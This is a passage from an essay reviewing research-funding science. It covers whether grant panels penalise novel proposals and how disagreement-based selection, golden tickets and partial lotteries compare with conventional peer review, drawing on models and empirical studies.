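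Peer review did better as Avin extended the panel's sight beyond two or three steps. A mixed scheme gave half the grants to the best proposals the panel could see and drew the other half at random from those it couldn't. This scheme still outperformed peer review when the panel could see four or five steps.

The lottery succeeds partly because of the model's favorable assumptions. Newcomers are scattered evenly across the map, so a random draw samples unexplored ground. Stanley says real applicants write cautious proposals because they expect a cautious panel. If so, a lottery would mostly fund cautious work until applicants changed their habits. The model also assumes that all scientists are equally able and finish every project. Polanyi defended peer review partly as protection against cranks, but the model has no cranks. Real lotteries usually screen proposals first to address this problem.

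Avin admits that the random new hills favour turnover among researchers, and that the model leaves out the advantages of experience, such as practical know-how and existing equipment. If the model included these, renewing grants might look much better.

The result is also only weak evidence against Stanley's defence of expert hunches. Avin's lottery does better than the model's reviewers without using any judgement, but those reviewers reject unfamiliar work by rule, so the comparison doesn't show much about reviewers with good taste. The runs with longer sight suggest that even a limited ability to judge unfamiliar work would be valuable.

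### How much novelty is best

In *A Quest for Knowledge*, the economists Carnehl and Schneider (2022) ask how far from existing knowledge a discovery does the most good. The lottery ignores this distance, and novelty search always selects for more of it. Carnehl and Schneider place all questions on a line and model the answers as a Brownian path, the continuous version of a random walk. Nearby questions therefore tend to have similar answers, and uncertainty about a question grows with its distance from what people already know. In the model, society makes decisions using the known answers and its guesses about nearby questions.

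Suppose researchers know the answer to one question and discover the answer to another at distance *d*. The discovery is most beneficial when *d* is moderate. If *d* is tiny, the discovery improves guesses about very few questions. If *d* is very large, many questions lie between the two answers, but guesses about those in the middle are poor.

A simple case shows the shape of the curve. Let a guess with variance *v* be worth 1 − *v*, or nothing if *v* is above 1. On a Brownian path with unit variance, the variance at distance *t* from one of the two known answers is *t*(*d* − *t*)/*d*. Adding up the worth of all the guesses between them gives the benefit of the discovery:

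*B*(*d*) = *d* − *d*²/6, for *d* up to 4

The questions beyond the new answer don't affect the sum, because they are worth exactly as much as the questions beyond the old answer were before. The benefit is 0.83 at a distance of 1, rises to 1.5 at a distance of 3, and falls to 1.33 at a distance of 4.

Carnehl and Schneider find that when two known answers lie far apart, filling the gap between them does more good than going beyond the frontier. Going beyond the frontier is best only when all the existing gaps are short. On this account, a funder who always prefers the most novel proposal will leave valuable questions unanswered between the discoveries it has already funded.

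They do find a case for moonshots, which they define as research on a question more novel than the one with the best immediate benefit, whether or not anyone has set a goal. Such a discovery is of little use at first, but later researchers can work in the gap between it and existing knowledge, where they are more likely to succeed and their results are worth more. Giving up the immediate benefit is worthwhile if the funder is patient and research is neither very cheap nor very expensive. The funder also has to reward success afterwards, because covering researchers' costs isn't enough to make them choose such novel questions.

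In this model, a stepping stone's value can be calculated, which Stanley and Lehman would say is never true of a real one. The funder knows how far each question lies from existing knowledge and can work out how much a discovery will help later researchers. The benefit doesn't depend on what the answer turns out to be, so a surprising result can't send the field in a new direction. The model gives a patient funder a reason to support work far from existing knowledge, but it leaves out the unforeseen connections that made the vacuum tube important to computing.

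Carnehl and Schneider illustrate their model with proteins. Proteins with similar amino acid sequences tend to have similar shapes, and a public database holds more than 150,000 shapes that researchers have established by experiment, so a funder could estimate how much a new protein differs from the known ones. Few fields have anything comparable, so most grant panels have to judge a proposal's distance from existing work by reading it. Avin's case for the lottery depends on how harshly panels treat proposals that look unfamiliar.

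## How grant panels treat novel proposals

Avin's simulated panel rejects anything more than about two steps from existing work. Real agencies have no such rule, and some tell their reviewers to look for innovation. Critics say that panels still impose a novelty penalty, making a novel proposal less likely to be funded than a conventional one of comparable quality. This claim is hard to test because nobody can observe the quality of research that hasn't been done.

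### The path of a proposal at the NIH

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), for decades the world's largest public funder of research, began its grants programme with a rationale close to the stepping-stone argument. Cassius Van Slyke, who ran the programme, wrote in a 1946 article that wartime research had often had to pass by promising side paths, but that in normal science "the bypaths quite often lead to more important findings" than the main roads. In *Taking Stock*, Sampat traces the agency's two-stage review to the same article. A committee of scientists, called a study section, judges the merit of each application, and an advisory council then considers the committee's advice.

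*Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) describes the steps in more detail. A referral officer sends the application to a study section and to the institute that might pay for it. A few members read it closely and write down scores before the meeting, considering such things as the project's significance and innovativeness and the applicant's track record. About half of all applications go no further. The section discusses the others and scores them, and the NIH adjusts the scores within each section so that they can be compared. The institutes then work down the ranking to a cut-off, which *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) puts between the top 10% and the top 20% for the NIH and similar agencies. Most other funders also rank applications by average score and stop when the money runs out, according to *Do funding applications where peer reviewers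 disagree have higher citations?*

A novel proposal can therefore fail because of its written scores, the panel's discussion, or a ranking just below the cut-off. Sampat reports that an internal NIH team recorded complaints that the system favours orthodox work as early as 1976, although the team thought well of peer review overall. The NIH made innovation a review criterion in 1997, but in 2003 the National Research Council still concluded that risky and innovative proposals fared badly. Those reports drew mainly on the opinions of people who knew the system, and researchers measured the penalty for novelty later.

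### An experiment at Harvard Medical School

Agencies usually pick reviewers for their knowledge of the subject, so a low score may reflect the choice of reviewer as much as the proposal. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by assigning reviewers at random in a real competition at Harvard Medical School. The school invited short proposals for research on endocrine disease and received 150. Boudreau and colleagues recruited 142 of the school's researchers, only some of whom worked on the disease, and gave each of them 15 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores.

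Reviewers never met, and they didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reading them. They gave each proposal a single score, from 1 to 10, for its likely impact on "disease care, patients, or research". The 12 best proposals each won $2,500 and a better chance at a later round of seed grants worth $1 million in total.

A librarian labelled each proposal with terms from the standard vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index research. To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues checked every pair of a proposal's terms against PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to see whether anyone had combined them before. They then ranked the proposals by their share of new pairs. A proposal with 12 terms, about the average, has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, so if 11 are new, its share is one in six.

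After adjustments for the topic, the applicant's publications and features such as length, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower on a ten-point scale than the least novel one. The difference came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the rest, scores rose with novelty, so reviewers seem to have liked some novelty and disliked a lot of it. In a working paper four years earlier, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, Boudreau and colleagues had expressed the effect as a drop of 4.5 percentile points in rank for an increase of one standard deviation in novelty, or about seven places among 150 proposals.

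The estimate is less secure than the random assignment suggests, because Boudreau and colleagues could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was. They also had the applicant information they needed only for people inside the university, which left 689 scores of at most 72 proposals. Before any adjustment, the correlation between novelty and score was just −0.03, which implies a gap of about a quarter of a point between the least and most novel proposals, or a tenth of the published figure. The adjustments are sensible, and adding more of them barely changed the result, but nearly all of the penalty depends on them. They also concede that very novel proposals may really have been worse on average.

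Boudreau and colleagues have firmer evidence on expertise, because they assigned reviewers to proposals at random. Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than the most distant reviewers did, but they were no harsher than others on novelty. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more flaws. Ranking each proposal by its closest expert's score would have moved it by an average of 32 places. This supports Stanley's view that averaging loses some of the information in an expert's judgement. But he wants experts to pick out what is worth pursuing, and the experts in this experiment mostly found more to criticise.

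The scores also count against Stanley's claim that experts start to disagree at the edge of their field. If he is right, reviewers should have disagreed more about the most novel proposals. They gave those proposals lower scores, but the scores were no more spread out than those for other proposals. This doesn't refute Stanley, because an unusual pair of subject terms is a rough sign that a proposal is at the edge of a field.

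### Panel decisions at the Novo Nordisk Foundation

The Harvard experiment did not include panel meetings. Feliciani, Christensen, Walsh and Franzoni (2026) studied ten years of applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder that uses both written reviews and panel meetings. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025) also describe the results in a survey of the field, *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda*. A proposal counted as novel if it contained terms, phrases or combinations that were new to the literature.

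At the foundation, reviewers score proposals independently, and a panel then meets to recommend winners. Reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar average scores. After the panel meetings, however, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones in the same call with the same budget and average score. The overall funding rate was 21.4%, so this is a relative reduction of 7% to 9%.

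This comparison is fairer than most because it holds the reviewers' scores constant. It suggests that something in the meeting puts novel proposals at a disadvantage, perhaps the bland compromise that Stanley and Lehman warn about. But panels meet to correct the written scores, and the same gap would appear if novel proposals had more hidden flaws and members pointed them out in discussion. The funding decisions alone don't show whether the gap comes from timid compromise or useful correction.

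The two studies also found the penalty at different stages. It was already present in the scores of Harvard's reviewers, who never met, but appeared at the foundation only after a meeting. Abolishing panel discussion might therefore help novel applicants at the foundation, but it couldn't have helped them at Harvard. Both results could be right, because the competitions differed in what people submitted and how reviewers judged it, and the studies measured novelty differently.

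If the Danish figures are typical, real panels penalize novelty much less than Avin's do, since the foundation still funded about 19 or 20 of every 100 novel proposals. But the penalty could accumulate over several grants. If a project needs three grants in a row and novelty cuts the chance of winning each by 7% to 9%, the researcher is between a fifth and a quarter less likely to win all three.

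### Novel applicants and new ideas

Other studies measure the novelty of the applicant's earlier papers, usually because researchers can't obtain the proposals. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025), in *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, did this for the European Research Council (ERC), which the European Union set up in 2007 to support "high-risk/high-gain" research. They counted a paper as novel if it cited two journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Franzoni and Veugelers report that applicants with a record of highly novel papers were less likely to win grants, even if their work was heavily cited. The penalty was larger for people early in their careers, but those at leading institutions did not face it. The panels seem to have tolerated unusual work from people they already had reasons to trust.

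The ERC data also show a change in behaviour that a study of proposals would not reveal. Early-career researchers who were rejected but could apply again went on to publish less work that was highly novel than the winners did, partly because they cut back on such work. This is some of the best systematic evidence for Stanley's complaint that applicants learn to hide their most interesting ideas, though there is little such evidence.

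*Does it pay to do novel science?* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2019) examined applications to SINERGIA, a Swiss National Science Foundation programme for collaborative work across disciplines. Scientists with a novel record were more likely than others to apply, but they received lower ratings and were less likely to win funding. Lanoë (2019) also found that novel researchers were more likely to apply to French programmes for new areas. Franzoni and Veugelers write in one place that the French applicants were no more likely than others to win funding, and in another that they were less likely to. Studies of this kind share a weakness because they judge novelty by the applicant's record, which can be more or less adventurous than the proposal.

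Packalen and Bhattacharya (2020) instead measured the age of ideas in papers that acknowledged NIH funding, dating each idea by when its term entered the literature. According to Franzoni and Veugelers' account of this work, the NIH was most likely to fund research on ideas that were seven to ten years old, and its support for the newest ideas had declined over several decades. The data contain only funded work, so these patterns could reflect what scientists proposed as much as what panels chose. Age is also an imperfect measure of novelty, because hundreds of laboratories may take up a new technique within a year, and an unusual combination may consist entirely of old ideas.

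| Study | Funder and period | What counted as novel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Harvard Medical School, 2011 | New pairs of subject terms in the proposal | Scores 2.67 points lower for the most novel than for the least novel |
| Feliciani and colleagues | Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2012–2022 | New terms, phrases or combinations in the proposal | Similar reviewer scores, but funding 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely after the panel met |
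| Veugelers and colleagues | ERC, 2007–2013 | New pairs of cited journals in the applicant's papers | Lower chance of funding, especially early in a career and outside top institutions |
| Ayoubi and colleagues | SINERGIA, 2008–2012 | Unusual pairs of cited journals in the applicant's recent papers | More likely to apply, lower ratings, lower chance of funding |
| Packalen and Bhattacharya | NIH, 1970–2006 | Age of the ideas in papers from funded work | Most support for ideas 7 to 10 years old |

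Franzoni and Veugelers conclude that the evidence consistently shows a disadvantage for this kind of research. Almost all the studies do find one, but they measure such different things that their results can't be averaged into a single estimate. A Japanese study by Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018) is a partial exception. As Ke, Pan and Mao (2025) summarise it in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, projects that won competitive funding were more novel on average than those paid for from institutions' internal funds. That advantage held only for high-status scientists, and among low-status ones the relationship was negative. Like the ERC results, this suggests that competition disadvantages novel work most when the applicant has no established reputation.

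### Why reviewers might mark novelty down

One explanation is that reviewers care more about whether a project will work than about what it would achieve. Franzoni and Veugelers cite research in which a proposal's approach and methods counted about twice as much as its potential impact. *Peer review* (2022) reports that, among moderate- to high-quality proposals, perceived risks influenced scores more than strengths did. This puts new ideas at a disadvantage because they rarely come with preliminary results. But in their 2012 working paper, Boudreau and colleagues attributed less than half of the Harvard penalty to doubts about feasibility.

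Another explanation concerns the score itself. Franzoni and Stephan (2023) point out that reviewers often have to express a project's value and its chance of success in a single number. Suppose a long shot has a 2% chance of producing a result worth 100 units, while a safe project has a 60% chance of producing one worth 3. Their expected values are:

0.02 × 100 = 2.0 for the long shot

0.60 × 3 = 1.8 for the safe project

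The long shot is worth slightly more on average, but a reviewer who thinks it will almost certainly fail may well give it the lower mark. Even a reviewer who multiplied each project's value by its chance of success would have trouble on a scale from 1 to 6, because the scale caps that value at 6. With a 2% chance of success, the long shot would score 0.02 × 6 = 0.12, far below the safe project.

Franzoni and Stephan therefore favour scores that let reviewers record the possibility of a breakthrough. With separate marks for value and probability, a funder could at least see which proposals have a large possible payoff. But the marks would be only as accurate as the reviewers' estimates. If the long shot's true chance is 1.8%, the two projects have equal expected value, and if it is 1%, the long shot's expected value is only 1.0. Reviewers probably cannot tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance in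 a field where nobody has tried the idea.

A funder could reduce the risk by judging many projects together, but most panels consider proposals one at a time. Even a large portfolio of long shots would carry some risk. If an agency backed 100 of them, each with an independent 2% chance of success, it would have a 13% chance of getting no successes. From 100 safe projects, it could expect about 60 successes. An official who has to defend the budget in three years has a reason to prefer the safe projects, even if she understands expected value well.

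Boudreau and colleagues favour a third explanation, that reviewers interpret unfamiliar ideas through what they already know and misunderstand them. If that is right, adding more reviewers won't help, since they will tend to make the same mistake. Officials who decide without a committee can be cautious too. Between 1990 and 2006, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) let its programme directors make small grants for risky research without outside review. Franzoni and Veugelers report that the grants were highly successful in producing transformative science, but the directors routinely used only a small percentage of the money available.

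None of these explanations requires objectives to be misleading. The Harvard reviewers judged proposals by predicted impact, the practice Stanley objects to, but Boudreau and colleagues had no comparison group that used a different criterion. Nobody knows whether the same reviewers would have scored novel proposals higher if asked how interesting they were. A novel proposal can also have a definite goal, so a penalty for novelty isn't the same as a penalty for lacking a goal.

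### Whether the reviewers are wrong

Panels do sometimes fund stepping stones. Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, give the example of *Thermus aquaticus*, a bacterium that researchers with NSF support discovered in Yellowstone National Park. The research could easily have passed for a waste of public money, but the bacterium's tolerance of extreme temperatures later made possible the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that laboratories everywhere now use. The NSF also gave Ronald Rivest, then a young computer scientist, a grant for "concrete computational complexity", which he used to help invent the encryption system that secure internet commerce came to depend on. These cases show that conventional review can let such work through, but not how much it stops, because there is no record of what unfunded projects would have led to.

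Penalizing novelty loses discoveries only if the rejected proposals would have done better than those funded instead. Novel work fails more often, so reviewers who mark it down may be making a reasonable bet. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) offer some support for this. They compared how often pairs of journals are cited together with how often this would happen by chance, then used a paper's typical pair to measure its conventionality and its rarest pairs to measure its novelty. The most highly cited papers were largely conventional, with a few unusual pairings. Ke and colleagues found the same relationship between unusual combinations and impact in a database of almost 38 million papers.

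The Harvard reviewers' scores rose with novelty at first and fell only for the most novel proposals. Carnehl and Schneider's model also favoured moderate distance from existing knowledge, so a panel that rewards some novelty but marks down the most novel proposals could be following a sensible rule.

Other research suggests that the rule is too cautious. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) found that papers that cited new combinations of journals received more citations on average than other papers, though their citation counts varied more and took longer to build up. In biomedical research, however, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015) found that work on previously unexplored relationships between chemicals was more likely to have a high impact, but failed so often that a scientist could expect to do better with safer topics. Published papers can't settle whether the rule is too cautious, because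 they leave out projects that produced no paper, and novel projects probably end that way more often.

*Is novel research worth doing?* (2022) examined peer review at 49 journals and found almost no relationship between a manuscript's novelty and the reviewers' recommendations. In physics, where there was some relationship, reviewers favoured papers that were both novel and conventional. Novel papers received slightly more citations in their first year. Since manuscript reviewers can see the results and grant reviewers have to predict them, this suggests that scientists don't dislike novelty itself and that the penalty on novel grant proposals has more to do with prediction.

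How well panels predict success is disputed. Li and Agha (2015) analysed about 130,000 NIH grants and found that panel scores helped predict later success. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports their main finding, that a score one standard deviation worse than the average for funded grants was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer patents building on the work.

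*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* also describes a reanalysis that found predictive power only in the top 2% of scores. Among grants in the top 20%, the scores had an AUC of 0.54, which means that in a random pair of one more successful and one less successful grant, the more successful one had the better score 54% of the time. Chance would give 50%. Even the result for the top 2% might partly reflect applicants' fame, which brings both good scores and citations.

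The findings are compatible because a wide range of scores can separate strong proposals from weak ones even if small differences near the top mean very little. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) found that, among work that panels had rejected, choosing by the panel's average score did better than a lottery on later scholarly attention over two years, so discarding the scores would lose some information.

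For novel proposals, the narrow band of scores around the funding cut-off matters most. If scores in that band barely predict success, an agency could fund some novel proposals just below the cut-off without losing many expected citations. This is a good argument for the modest version of Stanley and Lehman's claim, and it holds even if reviewers are right that very novel work is worse on average. It doesn't support funding proposals that reviewers score near the bottom.

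The most suggestive sign that panels lose something valuable comes from a British funder of engineering and physical sciences. Banal-Estañol, Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2019) found that interdisciplinary teams were less likely to win its grants but tended to be more successful when they did. One would expect this if reviewers held those teams to a higher standard. However, interdisciplinary work isn't necessarily novel, and we can't tell from the winners' success how the teams that narrowly missed out would have done. To find out, a funder would have to fund some of the proposals its panel had rejected.

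## Replacing consensus: divided reviews, golden tickets and lotteries

Stanley and Lehman take agreement among reviewers as a sign that an idea is familiar, so they suggest that funders should sometimes back a proposal that divides them. A funder who accepts this could count disagreement in a proposal's favor, let one reviewer overrule the others, or choose by lottery among proposals that the panel can't reliably separate.

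### What an average hides

Suppose four reviewers score proposals from 1 to 6, where 6 is the best mark. These four proposals have the same average:

| Proposal | Scores | Average | Variance | Gap between the top two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6, 6, 2, 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 6, 4, 3, 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how much the reviewers disagree. An agency that ranks by average score treats the four proposals as equals, and would fund a proposal with scores of 5, 5, 4 and 4 before any of them. Half the panel gave proposal B the highest possible mark, but this makes no difference to its rank.

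Jonathan Linton, who holds a chair in technology management at Sheffield University, gives an example from cancer research. Some researchers believe that tumours stimulate the growth of blood vessels, while others believe that they form their own substitute. On a panel balanced between the two schools, each side would mark down the other's proposals, and the money would go to something less controversial. Linton wants funders to account for the spread of scores using the Black–Scholes model, which investors use to price options. An option to buy a share at a fixed price is worth more when the share is volatile, because the holder gains if the price soars and can decline to buy if it collapses.

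The comparison works only if disagreement among reviewers indicates a wide range of possible results. Suppose each extra point doubles a project's value, so that a project that deserves a 2 is worth 4 units, one that deserves a 4 is worth 16, and one that deserves a 6 is worth 64. If the two halves of the panel are equally likely to be right about proposal B, its expected value is:

½ × 64 + ½ × 4 = 34

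That is more than twice the value of proposal A. But if B really deserves a 4 and the reviewers made larger errors in judging it, it is worth 16, the same as A. The scores are identical in both cases, so a funder can't tell from them alone which applies.

Decision-makers don't always strictly follow the average review score. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) examines the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Among papers with high averages, the rejected ones had more varied scores, which suggests that one very negative review could outweigh several good ones. Among papers with low averages, the accepted ones had more varied scores, so a few enthusiastic reviewers could sometimes get a paper accepted. In the borderline group, which included most of the difficult decisions, agreement among reviewers improved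 a paper's chances.

### What scientists say they would fund

The best way to test a rule that rewards disagreement would be to assign applications to different funding rules at random and follow the results for many years. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) thought such an experiment politically infeasible, and they couldn't use individual reviewers' scores because the NIH wouldn't give them to researchers. In *Choose Your Moments*, they instead asked biomedical scientists to make hypothetical funding decisions.

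All the participants had won NIH grants. In the main experiment, 313 of them each ranked four sets of four projects. Each project had a real title and abstract from an earlier grant, along with 30 invented scores from 1 to 9 and their average and standard deviation. Because Carson and colleagues assigned the scores independently of the projects, they could measure how much the scores influenced the rankings.

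The scientists cared mostly about the average score. A one-standard-deviation increase in a project's average raised its chance of selection by 18 percentage points, from a baseline of 33%. The same increase in variance raised it by 1.8 percentage points. The standard error implies a range of roughly 0.7 to 3 percentage points, so the preference for disagreement is probably real but small. The scientists would accept an average score 0.1 points lower for one more unit of variance. At that rate, a variance of 4, like proposal B's, would make up for an average 0.4 points lower.

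However, the scientists showed no extra liking for scores that fell into two opposed groups, the pattern in proposal B and the one Stanley and Lehman's suggestion brings to mind. Carson and colleagues conclude that the scientists valued healthy disagreement rather than a sharp split. This conclusion is less certain than the main result, because few of the invented panels were split this way and the estimate is imprecise.

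Scientists whose work was closer to a project's topic had a stronger preference for projects that divided reviewers, while those far from the topic had almost no such preference. This partly supports Stanley's trust in experts, but it is in some tension with the Harvard experiment, in which the experts closest to the topic gave the lowest scores. An expert may score a proposal harshly and still think that a divided panel is a good sign.

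In a second experiment, 250 other scientists each chose four projects out of ten and then had to drop one because of a budget cut. They tended to drop a project with more varied scores than the ones they kept. When they had money for a fifth project instead, they didn't favour projects with varied scores. If real officials behave the same way, tight budgets will hurt controversial work, but a larger budget won't automatically help it.

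Carson and colleagues then applied the scientists' preferences to four sets of scores. This would change 4% to 6% of funding decisions, depending on the share of proposals funded. Using the preferences of scientists closest to the topic would change about 10%. They suggest that an agency could come close to these preferences by using variance only to break ties.

The experiment measures what scientists prefer, not whether their choices would produce better research. The participants had no money at stake and never saw any results. Only 9.2% of the scientists Carson and colleagues reached completed either experiment, and those who did may have been unusually interested in reforming peer review.

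### What became of disputed work

In *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018) followed 227 successful applications out of 2,063 submitted to the American Institute of Biological Sciences between 1999 and 2006. A typical panel had ten reviewers. For each grant, Barnett and colleagues added up the citations to its publications and adjusted them for field and year.

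Grants with the best average scores received about twice the usual number of citations, but Barnett and colleagues detected no link between reviewers' disagreement and citations. On their transformed scale, the estimate was 0.7 for the standard deviation of the scores (95% confidence interval −1.3 to 2.7) and −0.1 for the gap between the best and worst scores (−1.0 to 0.8). The middle half of citation counts covered a slightly narrower range for disputed grants than for others. If disagreement were a sign of risk, disputed grants should have had more failures and more great successes, and so a wider range.

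This is a weak test of Stanley and Lehman's suggestion, because it includes only proposals that won funding. In this sample, the spread of scores was closely related to the worst score and almost unrelated to the best one. The disputed grants therefore mostly resembled proposal D, which all but one reviewer liked. Proposals like B and C would seldom have averaged well enough to win, so Barnett and colleagues couldn't see what became of them.

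Avin, who built the funding model in which a lottery beat peer review, refereed the paper with Steven Wooding and reanalysed the data. They supposed that the funder had half the money and compared two ways of choosing among the second-best group of proposals. Choosing by disagreement gave 13% fewer total citations than choosing by average score, but its most successful grant had a citation score of 35.9, compared with 19.9 for the most successful grant chosen by average. One would expect this pattern if choosing by consensus raised the average but missed rare successes. But the pattern depends heavily on one grant, and Barnett and colleagues replied that the middle half of the results varied more when grants were chosen by average.

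Haining Wang (2026) avoided the problem of missing rejections by using ICLR papers, because the conference also publishes reviews of rejected work. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* took 10,625 papers rejected from 2017 to 2024 and tested which rule would have picked the best ones. For each year, a rule could select a number of rejected papers equal to 10% of the acceptances. Wang then compared the selected papers' citations over about two years with those expected from a lottery among all the rejected papers.

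| Rule for choosing among rejected papers | Difference from a lottery, in citation percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Greatest variance | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Strongest lone support | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Wang measured lone support by the gap between the two highest scores, adjusted for the average score and the number of reviewers. This rule would pick out proposal C but not B, whose two supporters agree with each other. The variance rule would pick out B, and it did a little better, though not clearly better than chance. The highest single score did well mainly because papers with one very high score also tend to have good averages, and its advantage disappeared after Wang adjusted for the average.

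These results count against disagreement as a signal, but they aren't conclusive. Xie and colleagues (2024) had found that papers submitted to the same conference received more citations when their reviews were inconsistent, even among rejected papers. Wang could find citation records for only 70% of the rejected papers, and reviewers were judging finished papers, not plans. The most important limitation is that a breakthrough barely raises an average of percentiles, because a paper can't score above the 100th percentile however many citations it receives. Stanley and Lehman's case depends on a few enormous successes, so a selection rule could look mediocre by this measure and still be worth having.

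A simpler objection to funding disputed work is that reviewers often disagree because the proposal is bad and only some of them have noticed. Barnett and colleagues distinguish disagreement about methods, which may be about whether the project can work at all, from disagreement about goals, which is more likely to be about how much a success would matter. Disagreement about goals is the better reason to fund a project. Both kinds produce the same variance in scores, so a funder would have to read the reviews to tell them apart.

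Programme directors at ARPA-E, a US agency that funds risky energy research, choose projects without a panel. According to Wang's summary of work by Goldstein and Kearney (2024), the directors favoured proposals that divided reviewers and ones that reviewers called creative, and the resulting projects did not perform significantly worse in the short term. This is more encouraging for Stanley's view than the citation studies are, because the directors combined reviewers' disagreement with their own judgement. The result is still modest, since it does not show that the chosen projects led to more discoveries.

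### One reviewer's choice

A golden ticket lets a single reviewer fund one proposal whatever the others think. Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation, has given one to every reviewer in its Villum Experiment programme since 2017. Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, reports that the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, also uses golden tickets in at least some of its calls.

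Reviewers who use a golden ticket before seeing anyone else's scores aren't under social pressure, but they may waste it on a proposal that would have been funded anyway. If they use it during or after the panel meeting, they can save it for a proposal that is about to be rejected. But by then they have heard their colleagues' criticisms and may not want to be the only person defending it.

Reviewers would have many rejected proposals to rescue with golden tickets. Wang found one public set of individual votes on rejected applications, from the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF). Of 239 rejected proposals, 53 had at least one reviewer who rated them above the funding line. Tickets could also take up a large share of a small budget. If a panel of ten reviewers with one ticket each can fund 20 proposals, tickets could decide half the awards, far more than the small undirected share that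 the modest version of the argument requires.

The golden ticket is the closest of these procedures to what Stanley and Lehman mean by interestingness, because it relies on one informed person's judgement and doesn't require agreement. Wang's results don't refute it, since no reviewer in the ICLR data had a ticket. A reviewer with only one ticket might use knowledge that the scores don't reflect, and might score several papers highly without giving the ticket to any of them.

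Nobody has yet published evidence that tickets lead to better research. Franzoni and Veugelers report that simulations by Feliciani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) suggest tickets could help avoid the penalty on unconventional proposals, but this finding is about which proposals win, not what the research goes on to discover. The published study of Villum's scheme, by Bloch and colleagues (2026), used interviews and surveys to learn how grantees thought about risk. Feliciani warns that tickets will change so few decisions that a funder may need many years to collect enough cases for a statistical test.

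A large agency could collect results on golden tickets faster. The US National Science Foundation's budget request for 2027 proposes trials of them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has suggested that the NIH give tickets to randomly chosen study sections and compare their results with those of the other sections. The IFP notes that there is more evidence about the problems of American science than about solutions. Random assignment would at least let the NIH avoid comparing proposals that a reviewer championed with proposals that nobody wanted to champion.

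### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers first remove the weaker proposals, and the funder draws some or all of the winners at random from those that remain. The Health Research Council of New Zealand started its Explorer Grants in 2013 and now chooses among them by lot, according to Avin's *Mavericks and Lotteries*. Other funders vary the procedure:

- **The Volkswagen Foundation** has drawn lots in one of its programmes since 2017. A panel first awards half the money to the strongest proposals, as Research Professional News reports in *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery, could randomised funding go mainstream?*
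- **The British Academy** began a three-year trial in its Small Research Grants in 2022. Reviewers assess proposals as before, and the draw comes only at the end, according to the Prindle Institute, an American ethics institute.
- **The Novo Nordisk Foundation** announced a three-year trial in which a committee picks some winners and a draw picks others. Mesa, in *Q&A: A Randomized Approach to Awarding Grants*, reports that it hoped to reduce implicit bias and fund more innovative research.
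- **The SNSF** also uses partial lotteries. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) proposes a statistical ranking that shows which proposals are too close to the funding line to separate, with a draw among those.

Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, make the fullest case for using a lottery at the NIH. If the agency can fund 10% of applications, they propose that reviewers identify the best 20% to 30% and a computer choose randomly among them. Proposals that lose the draw would go into the next one, four months later, without revision. Each researcher could enter only one proposal per draw, and new investigators could have a separate lottery with better odds.

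Suppose 100 applications arrive, 25 are good enough to enter the draw and 10 win, so each of the 25 has a 40% chance. The 15 losers stay in the pool, and if another 25 good proposals join them, the chance in the second draw falls to 25%. The limit of one entry per researcher would slow this decline but probably not stop it. Fang and Casadevall would welcome the publicity, because the public could see how much good research goes unfunded.

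They argue that the present system is already partly a lottery, but an unfair one. An Australian analysis supports the claim that chance plays a part. Graves and colleagues (2011) used the variation in reviewers' scores to estimate that 59% of 620 successful applications would sometimes have lost if the funder had drawn different reviewers.

### Fairness, effort and discovery

Fang and Casadevall say that the main advantage of a lottery is fairness. A random draw can't favour a famous university or penalise an unfamiliar idea among the proposals entered, but it doesn't correct bias in how reviewers choose those proposals. If reviewers admit 30% of conventional proposals and 20% of equally good novel ones, the conventional proposals are still one and a half times as likely to be funded.

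How much a lottery helps novel proposals therefore depends on the stage of review at which they are penalized. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the disadvantage appeared after panel meetings, so a draw among proposals with similar scores could remove it, which would mean one or two more grants per hundred novel proposals. A draw would have helped less at Harvard, where low scores might have kept many of the most novel proposals out of it.

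Lotteries may also save applicants effort. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) argues that competitions waste researchers' time whenever there are fewer grants than good proposals, because applicants keep improving their proposals to beat one another, but the number of winners stays the same. Simplifying the application form doesn't help much. Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation introduced a two-stage competition partly to reduce the workload, found that the total workload hardly fell, and later abandoned it. In a lottery, applicants have little reason to keep polishing a proposal that is already good enough to enter.

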